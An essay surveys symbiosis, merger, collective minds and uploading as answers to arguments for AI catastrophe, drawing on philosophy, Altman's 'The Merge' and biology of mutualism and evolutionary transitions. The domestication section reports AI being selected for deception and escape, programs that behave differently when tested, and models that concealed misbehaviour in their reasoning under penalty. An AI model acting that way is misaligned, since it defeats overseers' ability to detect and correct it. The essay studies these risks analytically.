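# Symbiosis, merger, collective minds and uploading as ways for humanity to coexist with advanced AI

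## What do symbiosis, merger, collective minds and uploading propose?

Symbiosis, merger, collective minds and uploading are four proposed ways for humanity to survive in a world with AI far more capable than any person. In symbiosis, people and AIs would remain distinct but form a lasting partnership that benefits both. Merger would join a human mind to an AI so closely that the two perceive, think or act as one system, and a collective mind would join a whole group of people and machines in a similar way. Uploading would reproduce particular human brains inside computers, so that some of the most capable minds of the future would be human in origin. Some of these ideas go back to the nineteenth century. Today people mostly use them to answer the argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to see which step of that argument each one rejects.

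### Where each proposal breaks the catastrophe argument

Philosophers have summarized the argument for existential risk from AI in several ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about a philosophy paper, starts from the claim that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control. It adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six premises and argues that an AI with bad objectives would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over people, because power helps with so many goals.

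All of these authors take for granted that the AI is somebody other than us. A version with three premises brings that assumption into the open:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. The AI is a separate party from humanity.
3. The AI's goals differ from people's goals.

The argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that a far more capable party with different goals will come into conflict with the weaker one and win. It is easier to defend the claim that the stronger party would win than the claim that conflict will occur. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. Deterrence is one kind of leverage, which is the ability to withhold something from another party, or to harm it, if cooperation fails.

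Symbiosis proposals can accept all three premises but reject the further step, because two sides with different goals need not fight if each has a reason to preserve the other. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposed ethics for a future shared with AI, uses coral and its algae as a rough model. The coral supplies habitat, the algae supply energy, and neither competes for dominance. Proposals for merger and collective minds reject the premise that people and AI are separate, since people cannot lose to something they are part of. Uploading proposals dispute the premise about goals. An upload would start with a person's memories and values, so its aims should be no more alien than a neighbour's.

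| Proposal | What becomes of people and AI | What it denies | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis | Two parties in lasting association | That differing goals must lead to conflict | Each side keeps a reason to preserve the other |
| Merger | One person and one AI act as a single system | That the AI is a separate party | The human part still shapes what the whole does |
| Collective mind | Many people and AIs act as one thinker | That the AIs are a separate party | The members' interests still count in what the group does |
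| Uploading | Human minds run on computers | That the most capable minds have alien goals | The copy keeps the person's values, even after enhancement |

This sorting is slightly oversimplified. Uploading answers the argument only if the uploads are the most capable minds or can control the minds that are. A world with human uploads and a much stronger AI with alien goals is still in danger.

Merger is often credited with narrowing the gap in ability between people and AI. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that an advanced AI should be compared with people who have state-of-the-art technology to help them. That weakens the capability premise, though how much depends on the size of the gap. But people can get this help without merging, since a person with a very good assistant is more capable and still a separate party from the assistant.

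People express hope for collective minds less often than for the other three. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, records the idea that AI might integrate humanity into "something larger", but only two speakers argued along these lines.

### Terms and tests

In biology, symbiosis means any long-lasting close association between different kinds of organism, whether it helps or harms them. It includes mutualism, in which both partners do better than they would without each other, and parasitism, in which one gains at the other's expense. Writers on AI tend to say symbiosis when they mean mutualism, which *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) criticises. Its game-theoretic model allows for a plainly parasitic relationship, in which a language model feeds off the information available to it while the user loses the ability to work without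 the model. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) uses a more careful label, "conditional mutualism under governance". In this theory, reciprocity strengthens coexistence and governance stabilises it, while unbounded coupling and changes that people cannot reverse endanger it.

In endosymbiosis, one organism lives inside another, as the ancestors of mitochondria came to do. A cell and its mitochondria now form a single evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on traits as a whole, so natural selection acts on it.

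Alignment is how closely an AI's goals match what the people it affects want or value. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A cyborg is a person who relies on machinery for part of their thinking or bodily function; in writing about alignment, the term also covers someone who closely integrates a language model into their work. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce their thinking and behaviour. A collective mind is a group whose members can be people, AIs or uploads, linked tightly enough to act as one thinker.

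All four proposals are meant to bring about a lasting state of the world with advanced AI in which humanity, or what counts as its continuation, survives and fares acceptably. Whether a proposal would achieve this depends on who survives, how they fare, and whether they keep a say in what happens to them.

Who survives depends partly on what kind of being an upload is. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that uploads would differ so much from biological humans that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans". If so, a world that contained only uploads would be a world without us. The answer depends in part on whether an upload is the same person as the one whose brain it copies. The number of survivors also matters, because it would be a catastrophe if a few thousand people merged and the rest died. Torres expects the very rich to keep everyone else out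 of any digital afterlife, but the evidence for this is thin (mostly that billionaires like gated communities and bunkers). Even without that prediction, anyone who proposes starting with brain surgery or brain scanning has to explain what happens to the people who never get either.

Judging how people fare requires a baseline. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses life before AI and contrasts it with what each party would get if cooperation broke down, which can differ greatly. When one side can hurt the other, the weaker side may accept a peaceful, efficient deal that still leaves it worse off than if the two had never met, so willing cooperation doesn't prove that people are doing well. Mohseni chose the pre-AI baseline because it is the standard implied by the hope for mutualism, but grants that some outcomes would rate differently under a standard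 of fair division.

As for keeping a say, Carlsmith counts the disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, appear to agree. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they wrote that they would rather go without superintelligence than give up "humanity's control over its own future" to get it. Humanity could pass the other two tests and still fail this one, just as a well-loved dog survives and fares well but decides almost nothing.

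### From Butler to Chalmers

The oldest text in this tradition is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published in the Press of Christchurch in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler argues that people are creating their own successors by making machines steadily more powerful and more self-regulating. He predicts that man will in time be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off that way than in his present wild state.

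Butler expects this comfort because the machines cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human tenders, so they will look after their tenders as a farmer looks after livestock. But the dependence is complete only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and people have every interest in developing them. Butler does not say how the machines would treat people after that. He ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if such a war is impossible, our servitude has already begun.

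Butler is hard to take at face value because he also claims in the same letter that meat-eating has made farm animals happier. Still, the reasoning in the middle of the letter is a complete argument from leverage, and by its own terms it holds only while that leverage lasts.

Nine years later Butler reworked the material for *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The chapters titled *The Machines* present a treatise that argues for destroying them. The treatise considers the objection that machines exist only to serve, and replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It argues that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make one, so people can no longer safely get rid of machines altogether. It presents mutual dependence as a trap, because it keeps the weaker partner from leaving.

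The treatise also argues that machines' inability to breed on their own should not reassure anyone. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble bee, but nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system, and people may do for machines what the bee does for clover.

The ideas of merger and collective minds begin in the same pages. According to the treatise, a man with a telescope is powerless to see the moon's surface "unless he tack it on to his own identity", and the crowds in a city street look from above like corpuscles in a vein. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalls a second newspaper article that treated machines "from a different point of view" and also went into the book. In the book, another Erewhonian replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies.

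The American psychologist J.C.R. Licklider brought the biological comparison into computing with *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which begins with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig. Licklider then describes a rather different partnership, in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work between decisions.

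Licklider's evidence that this would help was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He knew that a sample of one was inadequate. The example also shows a gain only for the human. A computer in 1960 had no needs for a person to meet, so "symbiosis" in his paper means close coupling between partners with dissimilar abilities. They lack the mutual need that holds fig and wasp together, so there is not the same reason to expect the pair to last.

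Licklider did not expect human-computer symbiosis to last. People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected "a fairly long interim" before then, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980, which left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. His account describes the decades that followed well, but later writers who use his phrase for a permanent arrangement are applying it to something he had explicitly set aside.

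The word "cyborg" dates from the same year, and its meaning has changed even more. It is short for "cybernetic organism", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* entry. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed it for a way of adapting astronauts to space instead of carrying an earthly environment with them. Their most concrete device is a small capsule, already used under the skin of laboratory rats, that injects a drug slowly and continuously. With a sensor added, the capsule could hold an astronaut's blood pressure at a chosen level without the astronaut's attention. The purpose was to have machinery handle such tasks and leave the person "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Present-day merger proposals would bring the machine into those same activities, which Clynes and Kline meant to protect, so the original cyborg is a weak precedent for them.

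In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) asks what place people could have once machines have overtaken them. He uses AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, to mean one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He finds four options for people in a world with such systems: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

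Chalmers dismisses extinction in a line. He sees isolation, in which people and AIs live in separate worlds or have little contact, as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism. Inferiority means that people share a world with AIs but are inferior to them. This may be unworkable, because the machines will almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and it threatens to diminish the significance of human lives. Chalmers grants that inferiority looks better if the AIs value our happiness above everything else, but he still much prefers a model in which people are their peers.

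That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and enhancing the emulation. Chalmers thinks that keeping up in the long run will probably mean giving up the biological core entirely. Merger is then a stage on the way to uploading. He describes several ways to upload a brain. One is to freeze it, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. Another is to send in tiny devices that learn to imitate single neurons and then replace them one at a time. A third is to scan a living brain without harming it, but no technology for that was foreseeable in 2010.

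Most symbiosis proposals would count as inferiority on this list, since they leave a weak party and a strong one in a shared world. Chalmers argues against inferiority on the basis of what people would prefer "from a self-interested standpoint", which doesn't show that integration is safe or achievable. He allows that enhanced people might be the first superhuman intelligences, in which case integration could come before any rival. He also allows that it might come afterwards, perhaps because the AIs have been designed to value our enhancement. In that case, integration can't replace alignment because it depends on the AIs already being aligned.

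### Altman's argument for a merge

The best-known short case for merging is a blog post of 2017 by Sam Altman, who was already working on OpenAI. The argument of Altman, in *The Merge*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, superhuman AI is going to happen.
2. People and that AI will be two different species.
3. Both will want to be the dominant species, and only one can be.
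4. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
5. So people should want "one team", all of whose members care about everyone else's well-being.

Altman writes that the alternative is for humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has no further role.

Altman's argument depends mainly on the claim that both species will want dominance, but he gives no reason why an AI would want it. Carlsmith's point about the usefulness of power could supply one. But power that is useful for something else is a matter of degree, whereas only one species can be dominant. Energy, materials and security can be divided in many ways, so if the parties want those, conflict does not necessarily follow, and symbiosis proposals depend on that possibility.

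Another problem with "one team" is that the word "merge" is used for symbiosis, merger and uploading alike. Altman's examples of a merge range from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Torres adds an example from 2016, when Altman told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" was having our brains uploaded into the cloud, and that he would love it.

I doubt that a single argument can do the same, and the friendly chatbot shows why.

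A chatbot that befriends people is still a separate party, so if it still wants dominance, it remains a rival. If it cares about its friends so much that it no longer wants dominance, that care is what ended the rivalry, and the AI is simply aligned. The argument from rivalry therefore supports a merger only if the merger really leaves no second contestant.

Electrodes do not guarantee that either. *The Merge*, Vance's feature for LIFE magazine, describes how Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, can move a cursor with his mind, but the cursor was never a rival to him. *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) is more ambitious. Bashkansky now works on turning non-invasive brain recordings into text, and she predicts that AIs will be "a natural, joyful extension of you" instead of a coworker. Yet in the morning she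 imagines for 2027, an AI agent has been working on her project for more than a day, and it starts new subagents while she makes coffee. Her thoughts reach the agent very quickly, but it still does its own thinking, so the separateness premise still holds.

Strad, a newcomer to the subject, defends the broad usage on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that how a person connects to a technology matters less than whether it makes them noticeably different from someone without it. This is true of laptops, and it concerns only what a person can do. The argument depends on Strad's other claim, that an AI that was part of us would have motives tied to our own. But this assumes that the joining has already succeeded, and Strad also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give a person full control of it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, has since made a separate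 case for becoming part AI, which raises the same question.

Altman writes that the merge has already started, because phones control us, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He also describes getting "extremely addicted to the internet" until he fought it. These are examples of close coupling, but by the biologists' definitions they sound more like parasitism than like the team he wants, whose members look after one another.

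His public position has since changed. In May 2026, Torres notes, Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. In November, he and Brockman published a proposal for AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify what the first limit should be or who would check that labs respect it. The limits are meant to keep the capability premise from coming true, the one part of the catastrophe argument that Altman in 2017 thought nobody could prevent.

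## When do unequal partners in nature stay together?

Unequal partners in nature stay together as long as neither can do better by cheating the other or living without it. Biologists know of several arrangements that keep partnerships stable in this way, but each has known limits and failures. Writers who hope for symbiosis with AI usually think of the successes, above all the mitochondrion.

### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

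Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy used by the cells of animals, plants and fungi, descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled microbe from a separate branch of life. Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist who has applied this history to AI in several works, describes the merger in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*. The two microbes probably began in a loose association and then spent a long time evolving against each other. Eventually the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. From then on the two replicated as one, so natural selection acted on the pair. The evidence for this origin is that genes in the cell's nucleus resemble those of living archaea, while genes in mitochondria resemble those of living bacteria.

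The bacterium then lost most of its genome. Some genes disappeared because the host made them unnecessary, and many others moved into the nucleus, which now holds the genes for most of the proteins a mitochondrion needs. A mitochondrion still has a few genes and divides, but it cannot live or reproduce outside a cell. Rainey describes mitochondria as "in essence, subservient" to the cells they power.

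Even the partnership between cells and their mitochondria needs a rule to limit conflict. In most animals, only the mother passes on mitochondria. Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that if both parents did, conflicts harmful to the offspring would be likely, and nothing would stop damaging mitochondrial mutations from spreading.

The biologist Kwang Jeon watched something like the beginning of such a partnership in his laboratory. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019) recounts that rod-shaped bacteria accidentally infected his amoebae. The infected amoebae grew slowly and starved easily, and some died. Jeon kept growing them without selecting for cooperation, and after five years they grew normally while carrying as many bacteria as before. Experiments that swapped nuclei between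 the old and new amoebae showed that milder bacteria alone did not explain the change. So a harmful start doesn't rule out a later mutualism, though the amoebae went through a great many generations in those five years, which is less than one human generation.

### Partner choice, sanctions and inheritance

In most mutualisms, the partners never merge as fully as mitochondria did with their host cells. They reproduce separately, so each might gain by giving less and taking the same. Biologists call this cheating, though the term doesn't imply intent.

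Biologists have studied the problem most closely in legumes, the plant family of peas, beans and clover. Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules on the plants' roots, where they fix nitrogen, turning it from the air into ammonia that the plant can use. In return, the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a strain that fixes less might leave more offspring than strains that fix more, as *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026) describes.

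One defence is partner choice, in which the plant lets in good partners and keeps out bad ones. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020) cites experiments in which legumes that were offered several strains formed more and larger nodules with the ones they preferred. But the preferred strains may not be useful. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017) reports an experiment with a mutant made to fix no nitrogen but otherwise identical to a working strain. Pea plants housed both strains because they could not tell them apart before nodules formed, which shows that a bad partner can give the same signals the plant uses to choose a good one.

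After the bacteria have moved in, the plant can also give less to nodules that produce little, which biologists call a sanction. To test for this, experimenters split a plant's roots and replaced the nitrogen around one half with argon, so that the bacteria there had nothing to fix. Nodules on that side quickly stopped growing, and *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* (2023) reports that long treatments also lowered the fitness of the bacteria inside. Kiers and others found in 2003 that soybeans appear to impose sanctions by cutting the oxygen supply to idle nodules.

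Sanctions are less effective than that experiment suggests, because in nature a nodule can hold several strains. In *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating*, researchers gave legumes a mixture of normal rhizobia and mutants that fixed no nitrogen. About half the nodules ended up with only mutants and about 40 per cent with both kinds, and in the shared nodules the mutants outcompeted the nitrogen-fixing bacteria. The 2026 pea study found that peas sanction whole nodules rather than single cells, so a strain that fixes little nitrogen can escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with productive strains. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) also point out in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that if a strain can gain by supplying slightly less nitrogen, plants have to detect small differences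 for sanctions to work.

A symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring needs no such monitoring, because it survives only if its host has descendants, so harming the host harms the symbiont too. *Mutualism in disguise* (2026) adds that this kind of inheritance often makes the partners more dependent on each other. A symbiont that moves between unrelated hosts faces much weaker selection against harming them. Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, measured the difference in bacteria that live inside amoebae. Bacteria that had to reach new hosts to survive evolved to be more infectious and did more damage to the amoebae.

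### How partnerships end

*Eigenism* took coral and its algae as a rough model for living with AI. The choice is awkward because that partnership is breaking down across much of the world. *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation* (2018) describes it as sensitive to environmental stress and unstable over ecological timescales, and cites work suggesting that it may turn parasitic before it collapses. The absence of a struggle for dominance doesn't protect the coral, because the exchange was good for both sides only under certain conditions, and those conditions have changed.

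A partner can also become unnecessary. Biologists long believed that every complex cell had a mitochondrion or some remnant of one. Then a team sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, where there is little oxygen. The team searched the genome for mitochondrial proteins and found none (*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, 2016).

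Mitochondria cannot do their best-known job without much oxygen, and many organisms that live where oxygen is scarce have only shrunken versions of them. According to *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes*, making iron-sulphur clusters, which many proteins need to work, was the only manufacturing job that biologists had found in every version they examined. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes for making the clusters another way. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers that they did so before losing the mitochondrion, because a close relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, has the same kind of genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion.

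Replacing one function was not enough for the relative to lose its organelle, which still has one job that biologists consider essential, a step in breaking down the amino acid glycine. *Monocercomonoides* and the other oxymonads have lost that pathway too, and *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023) concludes that this was probably the last step towards losing the mitochondrion. None of the three oxymonads in that study had any convincing trace of one. The oxymonads lost their mitochondria at least 100 million years ago and have since evolved a wide range of shapes and specialised structures.

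So the cell kept its partner while it still needed it for one essential job, and flourished after that need was gone. For anyone who hopes AI will keep needing people, how many things people do for AI matters less than whether at least one of those things will never have a substitute.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how both kinds of failure could happen with AI. In the model, an "aligned" AI system spends some of its resources on helping people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication. Helping leaves a system with less to spend on replication, but a larger or richer human population benefits every AI lineage, including those that contributed nothing. Aligned systems therefore gain no advantage over self-directed ones if people reward AI systems in general.

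Selection can favour AI systems that help people if people insure them against failure. Copies of one AI share the same weights (the numbers set by training) and often the same computers, so they can all fail together. If people restore only the systems that have helped them, a lineage that gives up some growth in good times to help people recovers better from bad times and grows faster over the long run. This works much like a legume's sanctions. Lo and Zhao find two thresholds for the case where people offer nothing except restoration. If people are too inaccurate in telling helpful systems from self-directed ones, selection favours giving no help, even when AI cannot restore itself. The same happens if AI becomes too good at restoring itself, even when people judge perfectly.

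Both conditions tend to weaken over time. AI lineages can invest in their own recovery, as the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* in effect did with their iron-sulphur clusters. As the number of AIs grows, each also gets a smaller share of the limited human help. Checking which systems deserve help takes effort, and people who don't check still share the benefits, so fewer and fewer may do it. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some helping but too little for humanity to survive.

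More reassuringly, when AI cannot restore itself at all, a decline in the human population makes AI decline too, and under the model's assumptions AI then cannot drive people to extinction. These results all come from equations and simulations. The thresholds are not based on measurements of real AI lineages, so we can't use the model to work out how close we are to either of them. The model does make precise Butler's argument that machines will treat people well as long as they depend on them, and it shows that dependence is not sufficient, because people also have to know whom to reward.

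### Domestication

In domestication, one partner controls the other's breeding, and Boudry and Friederich use this as the test of whether an animal is domesticated in *The Selfish Machine*. House cats barely meet this test, since most choose their own mates. An animal that regains control of its own reproduction has gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that natural selection among AIs would make them selfish and eager to dominate. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. But dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed the aggressive animals or kept them from having offspring. The outcome depends heavily on who does the selecting, and so far people decide which AI systems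 get built, copied and released. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

The dispute is about how long people can stay in charge of the breeding. In the abstract of a 2026 paper, reprinted by The Living Library, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry contrast a "breeder" scenario, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, with an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment. They warn that even breeders may struggle to control AI. Thousands of years of selection made farm animals easier to control, but selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping, according to the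 HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Imperfect control over reproduction also selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics do for resistant bacteria.

Rainey's essay gives an example of the last point. The computer scientist Charles Ofria kept populations of self-copying programs, which were short strings of instructions with no intelligence. To stop the fastest copiers from taking over, he measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. Mutants that paused in the test environment and copied themselves quickly everywhere else soon spread. When Ofria randomised the test environment, further mutants evolved that got past that too.

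Müller and his co-authors have since objected that people will have to judge advanced AI by its outward behaviour, because nobody will understand its workings. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but Ofria's programs, unlike dogs, evolved to behave differently when tested. Boudry could reply that those programs copied themselves, while people make all the copies of today's AI models. Yet Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which models hid misbehaviour without any self-copying. Developers penalised the models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. Control over reproduction is therefore weaker protection than the comparison with dogs implies, although still much better than none. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing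 self-replicating AI agents.

Domestication is also the clearest case in nature of a very unequal partnership that lasts. The weaker side can become numerous. Boudry and Friederich cite a figure that people and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the weight of all mammals on Earth. But a hen or a cow has no say in how it lives or when it dies. If people became the domesticated partner, as Butler predicted, they could be numerous and secure, but that future could still fail the tests of how people fare and whether they keep a say.

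### From partnership to a single individual

Biologists class the merger of two partners into one organism as a major evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a single evolutionary individual. In such transitions, genes joined into chromosomes, an archaeon and a bacterium became the complex cell, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies that behave much like one organism.

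A transition is fraternal when the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body, and egalitarian when they are unrelated, like the archaeon and the bacterium. "Egalitarian" refers only to these separate origins, and the partners need not be equal afterwards. Related cells already share their genes, so the hard part is evolving a way for the group to reproduce. Unrelated partners can already reproduce separately, so the hard part is getting them to reproduce together, so that the offspring of the pair resemble the pair.

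Rainey thinks that a fraternal transition among humans is close to impossible. Societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives do, and people would have strong reasons to break any rules meant to make societies reproduce that way. An egalitarian transition between people and AI looks much easier to him, because rules imposed from outside can drive it at first.

An experiment with two strains of bacteria shows how unequal partners can be kept together. The strains were identical except that one glowed red and the other green, and the green one grew slightly faster. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which look yellow. Every two days they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and started the next 60 with two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others. After 35 rounds the communities were still mixed. In a comparison where chance decided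 which communities survived, the green strain had taken over completely. Neither strain had any tendency to cooperate. Selection acted on whole communities only because of the experimenters' rule. Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold and expects the partners to evolve ways of staying together that would outlast it. His evidence for this comes from mathematical models, since the bacteria in this experiment did not evolve any.

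For people and AI, the scaffold could be a law that requires everyone to carry a personal AI and the contents of a parent's AI to be copied to the child's. Families would then differ in their AIs as well as their genes and pass both on, so selection could act on the combination. In 2023 Rainey called transitions like this "imminently realizable".

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine a single AI system spread throughout society that advises people and mediates between them but does not reproduce. No one would need to plan it, because economic competition could favour the groups that relied on it most. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they point to, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and a growing reliance on it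 for memory and decisions. In the future they describe, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information.

### Rainey's three routes and what they lack

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sorts these possibilities into three routes. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from inside the lineage, as AI comes from people, and not from outside, as the bacterium did. The paper sets out conditions but does not predict that anyone will meet them, as *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Society, 2026) stresses.

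In the 2025 scenario, one of the routes, AI persists and improves without having offspring. Current language models roughly fit this description, since developers retrain and update them while the service continues. Such systems can change which people thrive and have children. But there are only one or a few of them, and they leave no descendants, so there is no population of human-AI combinations for selection to act on. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI.

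Another route begins with AI lineages that reproduce and vary by themselves, then form partnerships with people. This is the closest match to the origin of the complex cell, and it would need the same defences as any other mutualism, including partner choice and sanctions. Today, however, AI does not control its own reproduction, and no AI lineage has a lasting bond with a particular human lineage, since most people can switch chatbots in an afternoon.

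Rainey considers AI inherited by children the clearest candidate. Some of this happens already, when a parent hands down a phone with its apps and data, but there is no reliable rule of transmission. Rainey doesn't discuss the effect of software updates. Companies update these systems centrally, often several times a year, and each update could overwrite whatever had come to distinguish one family's AI from another's. Selection can have little effect without lasting differences between families.

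Time is a problem for all three routes. Selection on parents and children takes many human generations of 25 years or more each, and AI has changed drastically within a fraction of one generation. The law that would start such a transition could be "imminently realizable", but the resulting new organism hardly could.

Businesses could get around this because they can hire people rather than wait for them to be born. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, observes that most firms do not reproduce today because training staff and rebuilding an organisation elsewhere takes a lot of resources. If AI agents held a firm's knowledge and routines, its owners could create a similar firm by copying the agents and recruiting new people. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that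 copied themselves best. Rainey, who credits Schönfeldt with ideas on this, expects that such firms would select, train or keep people according to how well they complied with routines run by the AI. This seems the most plausible of these paths in the near term. The people involved would be easier to replace than mitochondria, which are passed down with the cell, because the firm could hire someone else to fill any position.

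### The mitochondrion's position

In every known transition, Rainey writes, the parts progressively lost their autonomy, which is a troubling precedent for anyone who hopes to join with AI. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and only a few of the cells in a body pass genes to offspring. In the complex cell, the archaeon's descendants became the centre of control, and the bacterium's became mitochondria, which supply energy. Selection acting on the whole does not depend on where the parts came from, so humans would have no special place for having made AI. Whichever part best coordinates information and reproduction could end up in charge, and Rainey warns that humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

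Hochberg is more relaxed about such a change, which he says in the institute's release would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many of life's great transitions took autonomy from the parts and produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is a fair description of the whole, but people would be the parts losing autonomy. Rainey's essay suggests that the prospect would horrify people today, while people inside the union might be barely aware that their ancestors had ever been independent.

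How much follows from this depends on what "autonomy" means. Some loss of autonomy is almost part of the definition of a complete transition. If the parts could still reproduce separately and compete with one another, as cancer cells do in a body, selection would go on acting on them, and the whole would not be much of an individual. So better engineering could not produce a complete transition in which people kept full control of their own reproduction. It is less clear that people would have to lose control over everything else. Genes and mitochondria never had preferences or plans, so the biological record contains no case of a part that had a say and either kept or lost it. But Rainey's business example suggests how people could lose other kinds of control, since a firm that kept people for their compliance would be selecting against independent judgement.

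The record also doesn't show how the parts fare, because evolutionary success is measured by number of descendants, not welfare. And a new evolutionary individual need not be a new mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human-AI combination would need additional organisation before it counted as a single cognitive individual. People could therefore lose independence in a transition without gaining the shared thought that merger and collective minds are supposed to bring.

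### Where the analogy with AI fails

People design AI systems, unlike mitochondria. Boudry and Friederich point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI is a marginal case. Engineers foresee some of the effects of a change, so progress can come in large leaps instead of small random steps. Developers also borrow one another's improvements, which mixes the lines of descent that natural selection acts on. If AI systems come to design their own successors, that would still be planning, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect it to favour selfishness as blind selection does. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats this as a new kind of evolution, in which programs determine what their descendants are like while people, at least initially, decide which lineages get computing power.

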